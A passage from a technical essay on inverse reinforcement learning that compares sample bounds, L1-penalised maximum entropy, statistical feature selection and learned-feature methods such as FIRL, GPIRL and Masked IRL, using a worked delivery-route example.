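The required number of trips grows only logarithmically with the number of features. With δ = 0.05, going from 10 features to 100 raises it by 38%.

Abbeel and Ng nevertheless ask for a number of demonstrations that grows as k ln k:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The extra factor of k arises because they want the vector of errors to have a Euclidean length of at most ε/2, so they require each error to be at most ε/(2√k). Since m varies with the inverse square of the permitted error, this multiplies m by k.

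Syed and Schapire measure the error by its largest component instead. This is enough because the weights in their game add up to 1, so an error of τ in every feature changes a policy's value by at most τ. Their bound for MWAL, the method in which an adversary picks the weights, therefore grows only as ln k. After correspondence with Abbeel, they believe the same analysis applies to the projection method, so they do not claim this bound as an advantage of their algorithm. They do claim an advantage in the number of iterations, which grows as ln k for MWAL and k ln k for projection.

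The table gives the numbers that the published proofs require when ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring errors from other approximations.

| | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, iterations | 33,000 | 424,000 |
| Projection, demonstrations | 12,000 | 166,000 |
| MWAL, iterations | 9,300 | 18,700 |
| MWAL, demonstrations | 10,800 | 14,900 |

These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but far smaller ones are usually enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng needed only 30 iterations for driving. Their grid experiment is a better guide to the effect of surplus features. A learner that knew which of the 64 regions carried a reward needed fewer demonstrations than a learner with all 64 features. The learner with all 64 features still needed far fewer than three simpler methods that copied the demonstrator's actions directly.

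### The logarithm credited to maximum entropy

Arora and Doshi write that the bound on the error in the learned feature expectations grows linearly with k, and that maximum-entropy methods reduce this growth to O(log k). They credit the linear bound to the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues but cite no source for the logarithmic one. They also list maximum entropy among the methods to which the linear bound applies, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement they describe.

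Whether the claim holds for plain maximum entropy depends on the kind of error. For the error in a policy's value, a logarithmic bound holds whenever the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The learner matches the recorded averages exactly, so its only error is the sampling error, and the argument above applies. That argument does not use entropy, so a projection method that matched the recorded averages exactly would have the same bound.

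Plain maximum entropy has no such bound on the error in the predicted probabilities. In the example with route D, one surplus feature and five trips give an infinite expected log loss 19% of the time, so no finite bound can hold there with 95% confidence, however it depends on k.

A more recent result does not establish the logarithmic dependence either. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Zeng and colleagues that a maximum-likelihood method reaches a stationary solution, where the gradient is zero, with a number of trajectories that grows roughly as 1/ε². With linear rewards, this solution is the maximum-entropy one. k does not appear in the rate, but the proof assumes that the reward's gradient with respect to the weights is bounded. For a linear reward, that gradient is the feature vector, whose length can grow as √k, so the constant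 in the rate may depend on k.

For maximum entropy with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the logarithm of the number of features. The penalty adds β times the sum of the absolute weights to the average log loss. Dudík and colleagues show that this is equivalent to relaxing the matching constraint so that each feature's average under the model only has to be within β of the recorded average.

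Write μ̂ for the recorded averages and μₑ for the true ones. The average log loss on the record is L̂(w) = ln Z(w) − w·μ̂, and the expected loss on new trips is L(w) = ln Z(w) − w·μₑ. If every recorded average is within β of the true one, the two losses differ by at most β‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Let ŵ be the penalised solution and w any other weights. Then

L(ŵ) ≤ L̂(ŵ) + β‖ŵ‖₁ ≤ L̂(w) + β‖w‖₁ ≤ L(w) + 2β‖w‖₁

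The middle step holds because ŵ minimises the penalised loss. If the features lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that β = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2m)) is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess loss therefore grows only as √(ln k), and the number of trips needed for a given excess loss grows as ln k. Dudík and colleagues compare this with a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights. When the designer keeps adding irrelevant features, the guarantee for that penalty can worsen as √k, though they note that the penalty may perform better than this guarantee suggests.

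They proved this for density estimation in general and did not discuss IRL. The result carries over to the trajectory version of maximum entropy if outcomes are certain, the trips are independent, and the designer scales the feature totals to lie between 0 and 1. An early version, *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* (2004), appeared four years before maximum-entropy IRL. Arora and Doshi may have had this result in mind, or the ln k in the analysis of MWAL, which they quote correctly elsewhere in the survey. Neither result supports a claim about maximum entropy without a penalty.

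The guarantee can also hold when the learner learns nothing. With three features, five trips and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 0.69. A uniform guess over the four routes then meets every relaxed constraint, so the learner returns zero weights. Its excess loss is 0.03, well within the guaranteed 1.53. Even if the recorded averages equalled the true ones, the learner would need about 470 trips before the formula gave a β small enough for any weight to differ from zero. In practice, designers tune β to a smaller value.

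### The penalty brings the units back

A modest penalty fixes the example with route D. The table shows results when the penalty applies only to the weight on the D marker, and parcels and minutes are still matched exactly. The lowest possible loss on new trips is 1.352.

| β | Predicted share of D | Weight on the marker | Expected log loss on new trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −∞ | infinite |
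| 0.1 | 10% | −1.24 | 1.488 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.36 | 1.381 |
| 0.26 or more | 26% | 0 | 1.370 |

In the last row, the L1 penalty has removed the surplus feature by setting its weight to exactly zero. L1 penalties are well known for doing this, which makes them attractive when the designer suspects that most features are irrelevant.

But an L1 penalty, like the squared penalty, makes the answer depend on units. When stops and parcels are always equal, the L1 penalty doesn't favour either feature. If seconds at the door replace stops, the penalty puts all the weight on door time, and the robot avoids the excellent route E.

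The designer therefore needs a convention for the units. In their experiments, Dudík and colleagues made each feature's penalty proportional to its standard deviation in the sample, which has the same effect as first dividing every feature by its standard deviation. This scaling is common in statistics, and they also justify it theoretically. The average of a feature that varies a lot is harder to estimate, so its constraint should have more slack.

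However, the convention fails on route D if applied literally. The marker is 0 on all five recorded trips, so its standard deviation is zero, its penalty vanishes, and its weight again falls to minus infinity. The theorem that Dudík and colleagues offer as justification avoids this by adding to the sample variance a small term that shrinks as the record grows. A designer who standardises features with ordinary software could easily omit this term.

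Standardising doesn't settle which combinations of quantities to use as features either. With parcels and minutes as the features, the correct weights are (0.139, 0.139), and their absolute values add up to 0.277. With parcels and a combined score of parcels plus minutes, the same reward has weights (0, 0.139), which add up to half as much. An L1 penalty favours rewards that depend on few features, so which rewards it favours depends on the features the designer chose.

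### Selecting features by a statistical test

Another approach is to discard surplus features before fitting the weights. Abbeel and Ng called for automatic feature selection in 2004, and Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple method for robots with continuous states:

1. List every state variable and every product of two state variables as a candidate. With d variables, this gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. Matching all of them would match the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states.
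2. Estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded state and adds them up.
3. Estimate the log probability of each recorded trajectory by adding up the log densities of its states.
4. Score each candidate by how well its total along a trajectory predicts that log probability, and keep those with the highest scores.
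5. Fit the weights of the remaining features by maximum-entropy IRL, using ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy for each new reward.

Step 4 relies on maximum entropy, under which a trajectory's log probability is its reward minus a constant. A feature that contributes to the reward should therefore tend to correlate with the log probability. The score is the F-statistic, which equals (n − 2)·r²/(1 − r²) for n trajectories and a correlation of r. The ranking doesn't depend on units because correlation doesn't.

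It does depend on how the designer mixes the features, and it can rank a surplus feature above the relevant ones. The delivery routes are a small example. The table uses five trips along A, B and C in the recorded proportions, and each route's log probability is the logarithm of its share.

| Feature | A | B | C | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Minutes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.67 |
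| Left turns | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.40 |
| Parcels + minutes | 0 | 5 | 5 | infinite |

The demonstrator doesn't care about left turns, but they score higher than either parcels or minutes because neither of those predicts the shares well alone. More trips in the same proportions would raise the scores without changing their order.

Suppose the designer has only the first three features and keeps two, left turns and parcels. Maximum entropy then reproduces the recorded shares exactly, with weights of −2.08 per left turn and −1.39 per parcel. If route D opens and has one left turn, it gets the same low score as A under this reward. If the designer keeps minutes instead of parcels, D scores only slightly below B and C. Parcels and minutes tie in the ranking, so the choice between a sensible reward and one that penalises deliveries is left to chance.

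A feature that the demonstrator controls perfectly can also be overlooked. A careful driver never collides, so the collision count is 0 in every demonstration and can't correlate with anything, even though it may matter more to the driver than all the other features.

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems, with 100 or 200 demonstrations each. In Pendulum the learner swings a pendulum upright, in CartPole it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings a two-link arm up to a given height. The table gives the average true reward over 10 test runs. "State only" means the state variables without their products, and the last column shows results for a policy trained on the true reward.

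| Task | State only | Random selection | Hand-picked | All candidates | Selected | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −847 | −214 | −221 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 8 | 93 | 115 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −500 | −500 | −132 | −135 | −74 |

Selecting features clearly beat using every candidate on CartPole. On the other two tasks the rewards were nearly equal, but the selected features produced a state distribution considerably closer to the demonstrator's. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations may explain the difference. This is plausible, but CartPole has only four state variables and therefore 14 candidates, which is not many for 200 demonstrations. They also fitted the weights with 100 plain gradient steps from random starting values, and how quickly this converges depends on the features' units. Using all the candidates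 may have done worse because the search was unfinished, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks, even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error. This supports the general worry about choosing features by hand more than it supports any particular alternative.

Later in 2024, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, extended the method to simulated walking and running robots. They added products of three state variables and estimated a trajectory's probability from pairs of consecutive states. They also included trajectories from a barely trained policy and labelled them as improbable. This should help with features that never vary in good demonstrations, such as collisions in driving, because bad drivers do have collisions. They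 acknowledge that scoring features one at a time ignores interactions, but say that the later weight fitting accounts for them. The fitting can only account for interactions among features kept by the ranking.

The resulting rewards had between 10 and 20 weights and did better on all four robots than rewards built from hand-picked, random or state-only features. On the two-legged Walker2d, the learner scored 3,108, compared with 1,233 using hand-picked features and 4,242 for the demonstrator. This time Baimukashev and colleagues did not report a run with every candidate feature, so it is unclear how much the discarded features would have hurt performance.

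## Learning the features instead of choosing them

A statistical test can pick out a relevant feature only if the designer put it on the list of candidates. Baimukashev and colleagues added products of state variables to their list, but such lists grow quickly. A hundred yes-or-no features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Other methods build combinations during training, or replace the weighted sum of features with a more flexible function.

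The demonstrator who avoids crowds shows why combinations can matter. For them, B beats C by 5 to 3 on weekdays, and C beats B by 5 to 3 on Saturdays. Suppose the demonstrator takes the better of the two on 60% of trips, the other on 30% and route A on 10%, and half the recorded trips are on Saturdays. The designer cannot measure crowds but records whether it is Saturday.

In a linear reward, the Saturday feature adds the same amount to all three routes on Saturdays, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Maximum entropy therefore predicts shares of 10%, 45% and 45% for routes A, B and C every day, with a weight of 0.301 on both parcels and minutes. The learned reward is the same for B and C, and a robot that always takes one of them earns 4 on average.

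Suppose the designer adds two features, Saturday times parcels and Saturday times minutes. The weights become 0.405 per parcel and 0.174 per minute, with −0.231 and 0.231 on the two new features. The model reproduces the shares on both kinds of day, and a robot that takes the top-scoring route earns 5. The original list contained the information needed to predict the demonstrator's choices, but no weighted sum of its features could equal the reward. Learned features can fix this kind of omission.

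### Classifiers and regression trees

The boosted version of maximum margin planning (MMP), which preceded LEARCH, builds combinations from the planner's mistakes:

1. Fit the weights of the current features by MMP.
2. Plan the best path under the learned reward plus the loss.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish states on this path from states on the demonstrated path, using the given features as inputs.
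4. Add the classifier's output to the list of features and go back to step 1.

If the planner chooses B on a Saturday when the demonstrator took C, a decision tree might separate the two with the rule "Saturday, and more than two parcels". MMP can then give that combination a negative weight.

FIRL, introduced in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), also uses trees, but it first estimates the reward everywhere. It alternates between two phases. The first looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal while staying close to a weighted sum of the current features. The second fits a regression tree to that reward, splitting on simple component features. Each leaf is a conjunction of conditions and becomes a new feature. The tree splits further where the old features were too coarse to explain the behaviour, and it leaves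 out components that never help.

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim also look for logical conjunctions of simpler features, but they use a Bayesian method that does not fix the number of conjunctions in advance.

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMP, boosted MMP and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in a simulated highway. The "lawful" demonstrator drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" demonstrator drove fast except near police cars. Both rules combine speed with another factor, the lane or nearby police, so a reward with a separate weight for each component cannot express them. The table gives the share of actions that each learned policy got wrong, the distance between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's, and its average speed.

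| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Distance | Speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Boosted MMP | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
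| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL chose the right action only a few percentage points more often than MMP, but it drove at nearly the right speed, whereas the MMP driver soon slowed to a speed of 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than random even on the distance measure, which is odd because it works by reducing that kind of distance. This might be the result of scoring one policy from its list instead of a mix of them.

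Boosting did not help MMP here. Levine and colleagues blame the many irrelevant features, because boosted MMP starts with all of them and cannot discard any. They also tried starting it with a single relevant feature, an indicator for driving at a speed of 1. The average speeds were then about right (2.410 for lawful and 2.538 for outlaw), but the lawful driver sometimes sped in the right lane and the outlaw driver often sped near police. They suggest that the classifier misses wider consequences because it uses only two paths at a time, whereas FIRL's first phase uses every state.

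FIRL's inventors chose the rival methods' settings and did not include maximum entropy in the comparison. FIRL also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so it has to construct features that make any mistakes look optimal.

### Maximum entropy with a nonlinear reward

GPIRL (Gaussian process IRL) combines a flexible reward with the maximum-entropy account of mistakes. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, treat the reward as an unknown function of the features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points depend on each other. Theirs is

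k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ Λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

where x and x′ are two feature vectors. A large Λᵢ lets the reward change quickly with feature i, and a value of zero makes the feature irrelevant. The method chooses the rewards and the kernel's parameters together by maximising

log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(reward values, kernel parameters)

The first term of the objective is the maximum causal entropy likelihood. The second term favours simple functions and few relevant features. A search can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so Levine and colleagues restart it from several random points.

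The kernel can compensate for a change of units. If the designer records seconds instead of minutes, dividing Λᵢ by 3,600 gives the same function. But Levine and colleagues also penalize Λ and assume a fixed amount of feature noise, both of which depend on units. Mixed features are harder to compensate for, because the kernel has a separate parameter for each feature and none for their combinations.

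Their main test was a 32-by-32 grid called objectworld, with coloured objects scattered across it. The true reward is positive in cells within 3 steps of one colour and within 2 steps of another, negative in cells near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. To see why a weighted sum fails, suppose the positive and negative rewards are 1 and −1, let a and b indicate nearness to the two colours, and include a constant c:

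- near neither: c = 0
- near the second only: w_b + c = 0
- near the first only: w_a + c = −1
- near both: w_a + w_b + c = 1

The first three equations force the last sum to be −1, but it should be 1. Whatever the weights, the reward is off by at least ½ in at least one of the four cases. Adding the conjunction "a and b" as a feature fixes this, because −a + 2(a and b) gives the correct reward in all four cases.

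The learners received from 4 to 128 example paths of 8 steps each. Levine and colleagues repeated each test in 8 random grids and measured the value lost by following the learned reward in the training grid and in four new ones. With 16 or more examples, GPIRL consistently lost almost nothing. Linear maximum entropy and FIRL improved with more data but still lost more than GPIRL. A penalty that favours sparse weights helped linear maximum entropy, as one would expect with so many distractors, but no linear combination of its features could represent the true reward.

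The experiment also encoded the same distances in two ways, either as the distance to the nearest object of each colour or as a yes-or-no feature for each whole-number threshold. With two inner and two outer colours, this gave 4 distance features or 128 threshold features. Linear maximum entropy did worse with the distance features because a weighted sum of distances cannot have a sharp boundary at 3 steps. It is therefore still sensitive to how a designer encodes a quantity when the encoding changes the span of the features. GPIRL did about as well with either encoding, though for the distance features Levine and colleagues gave it a special kernel suited to sharp boundaries.

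They also ran a highway test like the earlier one, with simulated and human demonstrations of a driver who slows down near police. With the threshold features, GPIRL did modestly better than methods with simpler rewards on the training road and much better on new roads. The simpler rewards had reproduced the driving without capturing the reason for it, which became clear only when the traffic changed.

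Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods. They expected maximum entropy to do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already has good features that span the reward. The results therefore show that linear methods do worse when their features don't span the reward, not that a linear reward is generally inferior.

They also ran projection, MWAL, MMP, boosted MMP and LEARCH, and report that GPIRL, FIRL and maximum entropy consistently did better. Four of these five are on Arora and Doshi's list of highly sensitive methods, so this is probably the most direct support for the survey's claim. Linear maximum entropy beat the methods on the list even though the features were full of distractors and inadequate for a linear method. However, the simulated demonstrators chose their actions by the maximum-entropy formula, which gives any method that assumes it an advantage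 in dealing with mistakes. LEARCH and boosted MMP can represent nonlinear rewards and linear maximum entropy cannot, so its advantage over them probably did not come from the range of rewards it can represent. We also cannot tell from a better average score how much each method's result would change with different features.

### Passing the gradient through a neural network

Wulfmeier and colleagues published a neural-network version, deep maximum entropy IRL, in 2015. The network takes a state's features as input and outputs a reward r_θ(s), where θ stands for all the network's weights. Let D̂(s) be how often the demonstrator visits state s on average, and D_θ(s) how often the model predicts. Raising the reward of a state raises the log-likelihood at a rate of D̂(s) − D_θ(s), so the chain rule gives

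∇ℓ(θ) = Σₛ [D̂(s) − D_θ(s)] ∇r_θ(s)

The learner computes the bracket with the usual backward and forward passes, then feeds it into backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradient. If r is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the feature vector and the formula becomes the familiar difference in feature totals.

The last layer of a reward network is typically a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, which serve as learned features. Feature matching still holds when the gradient of the likelihood is zero, meaning that the model's average totals of these features equal the demonstrator's. But the likelihood is no longer concave in the weights, so training from different starting points can lead to different rewards.

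An invertible linear transformation of the inputs does not change which rewards the network can represent, because its first layer can undo the transformation. As with a linear reward, the inputs' units of measurement can still affect training.

Wulfmeier and colleagues' method matched GPIRL on objectworld and did better on binaryworld, where each cell is blue or red. The reward in binaryworld is 1 if exactly four of the nine cells in a 3-by-3 block are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. If the colours are random, the best weighted sum of the nine cells explains only about 5% of the variation in this reward. GPIRL struggles because its kernel favours similar rewards for similar blocks, whereas changing one cell here can move the reward from 1 to −1.

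### Features from the demonstrator's policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build features without any list of reward features. Their method, CR-IRL, starts from the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is the best in some class of policies with adjustable parameters θ. A small change in θ then can't improve the policy, so

Σ d(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) = 0

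where d(s, a) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and Q is the value of that action. CR-IRL turns this condition into a reward:

1. Fit a policy π_θ to the recorded actions.
2. Find a set of functions Q that span all the solutions of the equation.
3. From each function, subtract its average over the policy's actions in the same state. The results are the reward features.
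4. Choose weights that make the demonstrator's expected reward fall steeply when θ changes.

Step 4 is needed because a zero gradient can also mark a minimum or a saddle point. Finding the best weights exactly takes too much computation in most real problems, so Metelli and colleagues use an approximation.

Assuming optimality causes the same problem here as it did at the start. Suppose the policy class can produce any shares of the three delivery routes. The recorded shares of 20%, 40% and 40% are optimal only if all three routes tie, so step 2 finds only constant functions, which step 3 turns into zero.

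Metelli and colleagues tested CR-IRL on a taxi problem, a simple control problem and a car that has to climb a hill. In the taxi problem, with 100 demonstrations, a learner trained on the recovered reward improved faster than one trained on the true reward, even when the demonstrator sometimes acted at random. Step 3 speeds up learning by producing a reward that indicates immediately whether an action was better than the policy's average, so the faster improvement does not show that the recovered reward was more accurate.

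"Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests maximum entropy IRL with the constructed features and finds that it performs poorly. The paper attributes its failure with a noise-free demonstrator to a bad estimate of the transition probabilities, which CR-IRL does not need. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well maximum entropy would use the features if the transition probabilities were known.

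With CR-IRL, the designer must choose a policy class instead of reward features. In the taxi test, the policy used the taxi's location, the passenger's location, the destination and whether the passenger was on board. Metelli and colleagues point out that a policy class with few parameters leaves many rewards possible, while one with many parameters can overfit. Even the most flexible class leaves one number per state undetermined. The recovered reward also covers only the demonstrated actions. A designer who penalises all other actions would rule out a good route just because the demonstrator had not taken it.

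### What the designer still chooses

A learned combination of inputs cannot make up for an input that nobody recorded, as with the detour through uniform grass. For the demonstrator who avoids crowds, recording the day of the week only partly solves the problem, because the day is a proxy for crowds. Suppose the market that crowds route B on Saturdays moves to Wednesdays during the school holidays. Route B is then worth 3 on Wednesdays and route C is worth 5, but a robot using the learned reward still takes B.

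The form of the function matters too, because a more flexible reward class contains more functions that fit the same record, and they may disagree about anything the record lacks. The table compares three rewards on two routes from the earlier examples, D (three parcels and two minutes) and E (six parcels and no minutes). All three rewards reproduce the shares of 20%, 40% and 40% exactly. Two are Gaussian processes with different widths, where the width is the distance over which the function changes appreciably, counting one parcel the same as one minute. Each row sets A's reward to zero.

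| Reward | A | B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian process, width 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian process, width 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

With the narrow kernel, the robot passes up E, the best route. The right width can't be determined from the record, because all three rewards explain it equally well. GPIRL estimates the widths from data, but three routes carry little information about them, so the estimates would depend largely on the designer's prior. The weighted sum does well here because the true reward is linear. In objectworld, where the true reward is nonlinear, the richer class transferred better.

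More varied demonstrations narrow the choice, but *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) argues that people rarely provide enough of them. With too few, networks that learn from raw states pick up accidental correlations.

### Asking people and language models

A person who knows which feature the robot is missing can teach that feature separately. For example, to teach the robot to keep a cup away from people, they might guide its arm from a position near someone to one far away. A network then learns to output a number that changes steadily along such movements. The robot adds this number to its features and fits the reward weights again. This helps only if the robot's sensors detect where people are.

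Hwang and colleagues use language instead. Their method, Masked IRL, asks a language model which parts of the robot's state matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The answer is a mask m, with a 1 for each relevant input and a 0 for each irrelevant one. The reward is a neural network that receives the state and the instruction, and its training minimises

maximum-entropy loss + λ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise added to input j) − r(s)|

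averaged over the recorded states. The first term is the negative log-likelihood under the usual exponential formula, with a random sample of trajectories in place of the full sum. The second penalises the network for reacting to inputs that the language model marked as irrelevant.

For a linear reward, adding noise to input j changes the reward by the noise times wⱼ, so the second term becomes an L1 penalty on the irrelevant weights alone. This would resolve the earlier case in which every delivery took one stop per parcel and the record did not determine how to divide the weight between stops and parcels. If the mask marks stops as irrelevant, even a tiny penalty moves all the weight to parcels, whatever the units, and the robot recognises route E as the best. If the mask marks parcels as irrelevant instead, all the weight goes to stops and the robot avoids E.

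A wrong mask does less harm when the record contains evidence against it. Suppose the language model marks battery minutes as irrelevant. Deleting them would leave a weight of 0.111 on parcels and nothing on minutes. A penalty of 0.2 times the absolute weight on minutes gives weights of 0.120 on parcels and 0.062 on minutes, so saved battery still counts toward the reward. Raising the multiplier to about 0.36 or more would reduce the weight on minutes to zero.

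Hwang and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: the position and orientation of the arm's end, the positions of the laptop and the person, and the height of the table. Simulated users wanted the arm to seek, avoid or ignore each of five things, such as closeness to the laptop or the tilt of the mug, which makes 242 possible preferences. The main baseline used the same network and maximum-entropy loss and received the instruction, but no mask. A second baseline set the masked inputs to zero.

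The researchers scored each learned reward by how often it preferred the truly better of two trajectories. Masked IRL matched the baseline without masks or beat it by up to 15%. The baseline needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. Setting masked inputs to zero worked well with perfect masks but badly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Since the methods use the same likelihood and network, the differences come from how they restrict the inputs. Maximum entropy alone did not protect the baseline from unnecessary inputs.

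Two experts provided 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. The robot used each learned reward to choose among test trajectories, and the researchers measured how much less true reward its choice earned than the best trajectory. This loss was 44.8% lower than the baseline's with masks from the language model and 59.4% lower with perfect masks, so errors in the masks noticeably increased the loss.

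Vague instructions made those errors worse. When a user says only "Stay away", the method shows a second language model the demonstration alongside the shortest path and asks what the user meant. The answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. With these clarified instructions, 70.5% of the inputs marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 53.1% for the vague ones. The share of relevant inputs that the mask kept fell slightly, from 91.0% to 88.2%, although Hwang and colleagues describe an improvement on every measure. Masking a relevant input is the more worrying error, because it can turn a surplus-feature problem into a missing-feature one. The team also trained the reward on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which probably inflates the final scores.

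Masked IRL can only discard inputs, so it cannot help a user who says "Keep away from the dog" if none of the 19 inputs describes the dog. The experiments did not test this case, because every simulated preference was a function of those inputs.

A language model can also write the reward itself. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use one in an evolutionary search that draws on the demonstrator's trajectories to repeatedly propose and revise programs that compute a reward. They tested it on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions and tasks in Android phone apps. They report accurate rewards and policies that compare well with those from imitation learning and from reinforcement learning on the true reward. Such a search needs a score for each program but no gradient, so it does not have to use the maximum-entropy likelihood. A designer can read the resulting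 code, which makes it easier to notice that a reward counts stops when it should count parcels.
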